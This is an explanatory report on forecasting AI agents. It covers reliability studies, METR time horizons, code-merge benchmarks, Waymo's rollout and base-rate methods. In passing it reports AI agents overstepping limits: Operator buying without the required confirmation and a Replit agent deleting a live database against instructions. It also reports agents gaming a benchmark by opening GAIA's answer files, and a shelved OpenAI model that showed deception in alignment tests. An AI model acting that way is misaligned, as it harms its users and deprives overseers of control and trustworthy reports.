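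The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

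Each agent attempted every task five times. The group then tested the agents with five rewordings of the instructions, with faults injected at a probability of 20%, and with altered data formats. After a task, the group asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and the language model GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and the group set it to zero where it could be adjusted. The results still varied from run to run because of tiny rounding differences that depend, for example, on how busy the server is.

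Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. The final results, on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, show accuracy ranging from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The agent with the highest overall reliability scores 0.83 for outcome consistency. Each task was run five times, so this score means the agent passed some runs and failed others on between 18% and 27% of tasks, depending on how evenly the runs split. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen, because it fails consistently. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem,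 so they vary more between runs.

Predictability has improved only in that recent models are much better at estimating how often they succeed overall. They still have trouble telling which attempts have failed. This ability is measured by discrimination, the chance that an agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. The 15 agents range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate one, which completes 80% of tasks, is at 0.54. Its owner would have to check everything, because its confidence barely helps to identify the fifth of the work that is wrong.

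Twelve of the fifteen agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, with robustness scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all clearly more accurate than earlier models. On GAIA, though, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for the next generation, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

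### Does the gap matter if accuracy keeps rising?

Some of the study's numbers have already changed. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of an earlier version with 14 models, gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. Readers then noticed that the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The old figures can still be read as the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The researchers also found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers, and that many had gone straight to copies of them online. They closed these routes before the final version.

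Two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, are a narrow sample of what people want agents to do. The researchers also used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and neither was Claude Code or Codex, the products that many programmers use. They set the temperature to zero, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in practice.

A more basic objection is that reliability will improve as accuracy does, because an agent that is always right is also always consistent. The researchers accept this at 100% accuracy but point out that agents are far from it. For high-stakes, unsupervised work, they think unpredictable failures would stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results reaches perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't believe this projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9%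 to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

It is unclear from the metrics how much the slow progress matters. Suppose an agent went from completing 20% of tasks every time to completing 80% every time, while failing the rest every time. Its outcome consistency would be 1 throughout, even though its owner could now give it four times as much work. The number of tasks that people can safely delegate could therefore grow quickly while consistency stays flat. Flat consistency is a problem mainly for tasks that an agent completes on some attempts and fails on others.

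### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

An agent gets a longer METR time horizon by completing more work. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon, like the one METR gave for o3, is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

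GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there thought the shorter figure was strong evidence against a curve in the *AI 2027* scenario, which projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. Later estimates supported that inference. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, but its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes.

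These pairs give a rough check on the idea that errors simply compound. If agents made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per minute of work, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (log 0.5 / log 0.8). The ratio was 5.5 for GPT-5 and nearly 14 for Opus 4.6, so compounding alone doesn't describe these agents well. More likely, tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, so that an agent always fails some short tasks and always solves some long ones. GPT-5's results on the two-hour tasks fit this explanation, since it always solved a third of them and never solved another third.

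METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about ten months if the gap between them were as large as GPT-5's, or fifteen months if it were as large as Opus 4.6's. As a rule of thumb, if the best agents complete a task half the time now, next year's best agents will complete it four times out of five. On METR's older estimate of slightly less than two doublings a year, this would take roughly one and a quarter to two years.

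The rule is fragile, though, because the 80% horizon is read from a curve with only two parameters rather than measured separately. METR (2026) warns that doing better on very hard tasks flattens the whole curve, which can lower an agent's 80% horizon. This may explain some of the 14-fold gap for Opus 4.6. METR had also enlarged its set of tasks since it first measured GPT-5.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon was near the top of the 2-to-30-minute range, so the next tenfold increase may be harder than the last.

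Neither horizon's success rate is close to the 99.9% that the Princeton researchers want for unsupervised work. Extending GPT-5's curve would give a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish such figures because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Long time horizons have also become difficult to measure. After METR corrected a calculation error in March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had too few tasks long enough to be difficult for the model. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

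METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

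### Passing the tests and getting the code merged

The tasks behind the published horizons are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can grade the results. METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work, and says that a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, though someone who knows the project may finish it much faster.

A natural test of whether code is good enough is whether the person in charge of the project accepts it. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes to their code without telling them who wrote each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which grades changes with automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed those tests.

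Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. After METR adjusted for this, the AI's acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below its test score. Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. The comparison disadvantaged the agents in one way, because they had a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

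Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, called blockers, and the lesser faults that would only make them like it less. A solution with any blocker scores zero, and the rest receive a weighted score for quality.

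In one task, an agent had to write a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8's code printed exactly the right text, but for warnings of several lines it used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. This was a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place. On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, the best result in June 2026.

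Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version, and many of the criteria test thoroughness. For example, an instruction might mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a good programmer would fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, about ten points below their scores on the previous version. Weaker models fell much further. Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%, which widened its gap with Opus 5.5 from ten points to 28.

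The score of 45.5% is an average mark, not the share of the work that maintainers would merge. Solutions without blockers can still lose marks for quality, so the share that clears every blocker is at least as high as the score and probably higher. Programs and language models grade the solutions using the maintainers' criteria, so no maintainer reads each one. The average also can't show whether an agent always produces mergeable code for the same half of the tasks or does so half the time on all of them.

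### What happened to the agents of 2025

In a blog post in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Later that month OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser for the user, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. In July the company combined Operator with deep research to make ChatGPT agent, which could browse, fill in forms and produce spreadsheets and slides. Altman advised users at the launch not to trust it with high-stakes tasks or much personal information, so by OpenAI's own account the product had reached limited release well before people could use it reliably.

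In March 2025 METR wrote that the best agents couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's. In his predictions for 2025, Marcus had expected agents to be endlessly hyped but far from reliable outside very narrow uses. *AI 2027*, published in April, also predicted that the personal assistants of mid-2025 would make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues give examples of failures in practice. Operator made a purchase without getting the required confirmation, and an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

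Altman's prediction was more accurate for programming. Willison's review of 2025 names coding and search as the two areas where agents had the most success, and even Dwarkesh made an exception for coding. Marcus's "narrow uses" therefore included one of the most valuable kinds of office work, so which of the two predictions did better depends on how much weight a judge gives to coding.

Coding agents had advantages over agents that book travel because code can be checked automatically. No comparable check exists for whether a hotel is the one a family would have wanted. A program that doesn't run produces an error message, and a project's tests catch many subtler faults, so the agent can find and fix its own mistakes before anyone sees them. Developers also use these checks in training by rewarding a model for code that passes, and Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in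 coding and mathematics to this method.

The programmer also reviews the result before it takes effect and can usually undo it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tools of this kind get a reliability "discount" because a person can catch a mistake before it has consequences. The discount did not apply in the Replit case, where the agent was working directly on live data. When an agent makes a purchase or emails a client, the user can either watch every step, which saves little time, or accept that some errors will go through.

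Models have improved a good deal at everyday computer work since then. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra still fails more than a quarter of the tasks, and longer projects, such as the party and wedding tasks in Cotra's forecasts, are more demanding.

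Even with a 72.6% success rate, Astra's reliability could vary widely for someone who wants the same errand done every week. If Astra has the same chance of success on every task, it would complete only 28% of them four times in a row. If it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, it would complete 72.6% of them four times in a row, and a user could learn within a few weeks which errands to give it.

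## What else slows the step from a working system to wide use?

An agent that did the same errand correctly every week would still reach few people if its maker held it back, lacked the chips to run it or needed a permit. After the release, customers have to connect it to their existing software, check its work and get used to it. Someone who correctly forecasts a system's abilities can therefore be very wrong about how many people will be using it in a year.

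### Safety holds

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its makers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecast of a successor to GPT-6 Astra by the end of that month would therefore have been right, but not one that named GPT-6.1 Astra.

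In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic wanted these organisations to use it to secure their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

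The public waited about two months for a Mythos-class model, and OpenAI's replacement came about a month after the date planned for GPT-6.1. Delays of that length rarely change a twelve-month forecast unless the expected release falls close to the deadline. But two cases are too few to set a base rate, and the delays may get longer. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

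### Scarce computing capacity

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, only its Pro subscribers got it. Altman wrote that the company had wanted to include the cheaper Plus tier but was "out of GPUs", the chips that run the models. Plus subscribers got the model the following week. In April, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July, because GPT-4.1 could do similar work and was much cheaper to run.

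Agents can strain capacity even when the number of users hardly changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that put no limit on their use of AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The developers' output rose to only about 1.7 times its earlier level, so the company was spending more than ten times as much on the agent for each change to its code.

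### Permits and liability: the driverless taxi

Driverless taxis have run into most of these delays over nearly forty years. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled a 1987 talk that showed a car developed by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Brooks thinks most people saw the idea as practical only after 2007, when the Pentagon's research agency held a race for driverless cars on mock city streets. In 2012 he rode on a California highway in a forerunner of today's Waymo cars, which was then a Google research project.

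Waymo, which Google's parent company Alphabet owns, began charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, usually with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public there, 33 years after the talk that Brooks attended. Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and ten times as many at some point in 2026, according to Oh (2026).

In late 2025 Waymo's service covered five cities, which CBS News listed as San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix. By February 2026 Waymo (2026) counted six metropolitan areas and was "laying the groundwork" for more than 20 further cities that year. That phrase did not promise 20 launches, since Waymo later used it about Toronto, where it hopes to welcome its first riders in 2028. In November 2026 Waymo had 13 operating areas.

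Waymo aimed to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to put California's total at roughly 357,000 a week in September. Unless that total grew quickly, Waymo would have needed more than 600,000 weekly rides from cities elsewhere, many of them new to the service. Nearly half the miles the cars drove in California were without a passenger.

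Permits can take a long time, as Waymo's launch in San Diego shows. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved driverless operation there on 21 November 2025, but Waymo also needed the agreement of the Public Utilities Commission, and sent it a new passenger safety plan with *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo admitted its first riders during 2026 and opened the service to everyone on 14 October, 327 days after the DMV's approval. It spent part of that time preparing cars and staff, so the permits don't account for all of it.

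The service also depends on remote staff. In February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They don't drive the cars. They answer questions that the software sends in uncertain situations, and the software can accept or reject their answers. In a March 2026 report, Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised the whole industry for secrecy about its remote staff. California has since set standards for them (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

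### Waymo's withdrawal from the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the problems that followed. On six occasions in April 2026, its cars drove past signs closing ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

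On 21 May Waymo announced that it had suspended freeway rides throughout the United States. It also paused its service in Atlanta while it worked on how its cars handle flooded roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026). It recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could use freeways without a driver and updated their software between 16 and 29 June.

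The date of the return depends on what counts as a return. Waymo told the regulator that it had begun to resume freeway operations on 25 June. But Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return as news on 29 July, and a day later Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, still expected it in the Bay Area "in the coming days". Waymo may have started with a few cars, or without paying passengers.

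The repair didn't solve the problem. On 5 November three cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere the same day. It had been offering them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

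If someone had asked on the day Waymo's freeway rides began whether the company would be offering them one year later, the answer would have been no, by a single day, even though the rides were available for most of the year. A question about whether Waymo would offer freeway rides *at any time* during 2026 would have resolved yes.

Waymo's average safety record was very good throughout. Its own analysis of 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo also said its cars' encounters with the construction zones in November caused no injuries or collisions. The regulator still acted because one kind of failure kept recurring. Since the cars share their software, one flaw can send seven of them into the same construction zone in one day, and correcting it means recalling the whole fleet.

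A single accident can end a company's service. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. Software companies and their customers face liability too, usually for smaller sums. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

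Driverless taxis are also expensive to expand. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division has other businesses, so not all of that loss is Waymo's.

### Integration, review and habit at a software company

The company that He and colleagues followed could expand its use of AI without obtaining permits or buying cars. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. The company reached the target in April 2026, the tenth month, when each active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, compared with 21 in early 2025.

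A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. The researchers estimated that AI caused an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the growth happened across all developers at once in early 2026, so it might be due to better models or to something else. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

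AI helped much less with old software. After developers adopted it, their pull requests rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance. The company started its main program in 2012, in a different language from most of its newer services, so age may not be the only reason.

Review became the main bottleneck. Pull requests increased 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them increased only 1.5-fold. The company coped largely by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests that a human looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that the code will be hard to maintain in two years.

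Habit affected how much developers got from AI more than whether they used it. After the last of the three model releases in the study, in February 2026, only 36 developers in the sample were still working without AI. Starting to use it raised output by only about 12% at first, and the rest of the gain came as people used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Some of that difference probably arises because people with more work to do use the tools more. Even so, it suggests that counting everyone with a licence would greatly overstate the effect of AI at this company.

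The company is a favourable case, with enthusiastic managers and unlimited budgets. Most firms were much further behind with agents in 2025, according to a McKinsey survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics. Although 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one part of the business, the share using agents at scale was below 10% in nearly every business function. Even in software engineering at technology companies, it was 24%. The survey doesn't show how much of this was due to the difficulty of integration and how much to doubts about reliability. Agents have also improved a good deal since then.

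### More code, but not many more releases

When a company's developers double their pull requests, its customers don't necessarily get twice as much software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group included undetected AI users. The table gives their estimates of how much output rose with autocomplete, with agents that work alongside the programmer and with agents that work alone.

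| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The rise in pull requests is close to the doubling that He and colleagues observed, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. That is low. If code (X) and human effort (H) count equally, a stage's output is

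(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%, because people would still have to review the code and decide what to release. The equal weights are only for illustration. If human effort had a weight of a quarter instead of half, the maximum gain would be about 59%.

The gap was even wider in usage. The number of new apps rose on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces in the study. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which can be useful without attracting an audience.

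### Two arguments that wide use will be slow

Brooks argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse four time scales. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes far longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build much faster. He noticed no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later nearly all the buses with AI advertisements had ones for agents. Mass adoption of a well-engineered product typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use.

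Brooks's main software example is the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs began developing in 1969. A free version, Linux, followed in 1991, and Brooks dates Microsoft's adoption of it to 2012. That is a strict test of wide use, since much of the web was running on Linux years before Microsoft, its main commercial rival, adopted it. Operating systems are also unusually hard to replace, because so many other programs depend on them. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening the cycles, Brooks replied that people had wrongly believed "this time is different" in all his examples too.

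Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton reliability researchers, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of people and institutions adapting to those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns will slow adoption most where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool hospitals used to predict sepsis, which missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

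The disagreement depends on whether AI will always need this kind of reorganisation. Factories had to reorganise around the electric motor because it couldn't adapt to them. But Dwarkesh's comparison with new employees suggests that an AI that could learn a firm's ways by itself would fit into the existing arrangements. He also thinks current models can't do this, so he could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about next year while disagreeing completely with them about 2035.

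### Did half the population adopt AI in three years?

The rapid adoption of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, seems to contradict these arguments. Stanford HAI reports that it reached about 53% adoption within three years of ChatGPT's release in 2022, faster than the personal computer or the internet did after their first mass-market products. If Brooks meant this kind of adoption, his figure of twenty years for software would look far too long.

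The 53% is the share of people aged 18 to 64 in an American survey who used generative AI at all, for work or anything else. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a programmer who uses an agent all day. The same Stanford report includes a Microsoft estimate that only 28.3% of Americans were using AI in the second half of 2025. A forecast that "half of Americans will use AI by the end of 2025" could therefore be right or wrong depending on which figure the grader used.

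Stanford HAI also cites estimates of how much American users value these tools beyond what they pay for them. The average in March 2026 was $125 a month, but the median was only $11.40, so a minority of users must account for most of the total. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out a similar gap in the same survey's August 2024 results, when about 40% of American adults were using generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also consider the comparison with computers unfair, because a household in the 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, while most people can try a chatbot free on a phone they already own.

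Programming is better evidence of fast adoption because AI use there is heavy as well as common. *Agentic Much* (2026) examined 129,134 projects on GitHub for traces of coding agents, such as an agent listed as co-author of a change. It estimates that between 16% and 23% of projects had adopted them, although the tools had emerged only in the first half of 2025. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing before June 2025 to about 90% by April 2026. Twenty years is clearly too long an estimate for adoption in programming, at least in firms that want the tools. Neither result contradicts Brooks's fifty years for reshaping an economy, which can't be tested with a product less than two years old.

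### Which delays software escapes

Software avoids most of the delays of supplying a physical service one place at a time. OpenAI made GPT-5 available to ChatGPT's users on the day it announced the model, while Waymo took about a year to go from five cities to 13 areas. Most chatbots and coding agents also need no permit before release, although European rules have kept some products out of the EU, such as Siri AI on iPhones. Even Waymo could update the software in thousands of cars within two weeks, but finding the fault and satisfying the regulator took much longer.

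Even software needs chips, which companies must buy and install before they can serve more users. Safety holds can also delay releases, and agents may face more of them as they get better at dangerous tasks such as hacking. Whoever uses the output remains liable for it, so a hospital or a bank will still want someone to check it. Better models could ease the shortage of reviewers, as they already have in part at the company He and colleagues studied, but only as far as people trust models to approve each other's work.

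Over one year, this makes access to new software much easier to predict than its effects. A new coding model can reach most of its potential users within weeks. Based on evidence up to mid-2026, a forecaster should expect the amount of code to rise far more than the number of finished products, and should not assume that people will use those products more.

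## How is a one-year probability worked out from past cases and trends?

Forecasters usually predict a launch date or the number of people using a product more accurately if they look at similar past cases before the details of the new one. Kahneman and Tversky called this taking the "outside view". They thought ignoring how similar ventures had turned out was perhaps the major source of error in forecasting, according to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017).

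*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) illustrates the method with a story about Kahneman's time on a team writing a school curriculum. The members estimated they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The expert had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

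The full procedure for an AI forecast has six steps, though few forecasts need all of them. The forecaster chooses a reference class, takes its base rate, corrects for the time that has already passed, extends any measured trend, adjusts for what is particular to the case, and widens the range.

### Which past cases count?

Suppose a company announced a product four months ago and it still hasn't reached open access. Five of the sixteen announcements tabulated earlier were in that position: Sora, GPT-4o's voice mode, GPT-4o's image output, Alexa+ and the personalised Siri. Four of them reached open access within the next twelve months, so the base rate is 80%.

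Five cases are very few, and if all five had arrived, nobody should have concluded that a sixth was certain. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, deals with this. After s successes in n cases, it gives the next case a probability of

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Four out of five becomes 5/7, or 71%, and five out of five becomes 6/7, or 86%. With 80 successes in 100 cases, the correction only lowers the estimate from 80% to 79%.

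The choice of class matters more. Three of the five products came from OpenAI and all three arrived, so a forecaster considering another OpenAI product might count only those and get 4/5, or 80%. The closest precedents for a voice assistant built into phones or speakers are Alexa+ and Siri. Only one of them arrived, which gives 2/4, or 50%. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as both art and science. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but may contain very few past cases. It is worth calculating the probability for several classes and staying close to the broad class's figure when the narrow one has only two or three members.

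Estimates can vary much more when an event has no precedent. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated about an 8% chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) by the end of 2036. Other assumptions he also found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

Laplace's rule is a poor guide to such events. It assumes that, before anyone has seen a case, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so it gives a 50% chance of success to something nobody has ever tried. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* recommends starting from a lower probability, based on similar events or common sense. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* argues that success rates close to zero deserve more weight, because many processes succeed only in rare edge cases.

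The rule's answer also depends on the unit of time. If something hasn't happened in two years, counting in years gives a 25% chance that it will happen in the next year. Counting in months gives 32%, and counting in days gives 33%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. *Survival Times and Probabilities* avoids the problem by using a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet.

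### When a product is already late

Five cases can't show how the chance changes from month to month, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of similar products ship by month 4 after their announcement and 70% ship by month 16. Out of 100 products, 30 have shipped by month 4, and the forecaster knows that this isn't one of them. Of the remaining 70, another 40 ship during the next twelve months. The chance is therefore

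(0.70 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 57%.

Of the 100 products, 30 shipped early and 40 more shipped over the next year, so a product still waiting at the start of that year had a 40 in 70 chance of shipping, or about 57%. An answer of 70% is too high because it includes the products that shipped early, and 40% is too low because it divides by all 100 products instead of the 70 still waiting.

The chance of meeting a fixed deadline falls as the wait goes on. Suppose 55% of such products ship by month 10 and 70% by month 16. A product that is still missing at month 10 has a (0.70 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or 33%, chance of shipping by month 16. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* proves that, without other news, the probability of missing a fixed deadline can only rise or stay level while the event fails to happen. A forecaster who enters 57% in month 4 and hasn't updated it by month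 10 is far too confident.

A question about "the next twelve months" is different, because the window moves forward each day. If the hazard rate is constant, the probability stays the same however long the wait has been. *Decay Functions* gives earthquakes as a likely example. The rate for product releases is less steady. The invented figures imply a chance of about 8.5% a month at first and 6.8% a month later, and the rate would drop further if the class included products that their makers had quietly abandoned. A feature tied to a company's annual software update might have almost no chance of arriving for months, then a very high chance in September.

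### Extending a trend that doubles

Questions about capability often have a measured trend instead of a list of past cases. METR's time horizon, for example, has grown roughly exponentially, which means that it takes about as long to go from one hour to two as from ten hours to twenty. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance, such growth forms a straight line that a forecaster can extend. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

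2^(12/d).

A doubling every seven months gives 3.3-fold growth, and a doubling every four months gives 8-fold growth.

METR's own estimates vary even more widely. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the trend after METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The table converts the doubling times into yearly growth. The last column applies that growth to 5 hours 20 minutes, the revised 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the longest of any model at the time.

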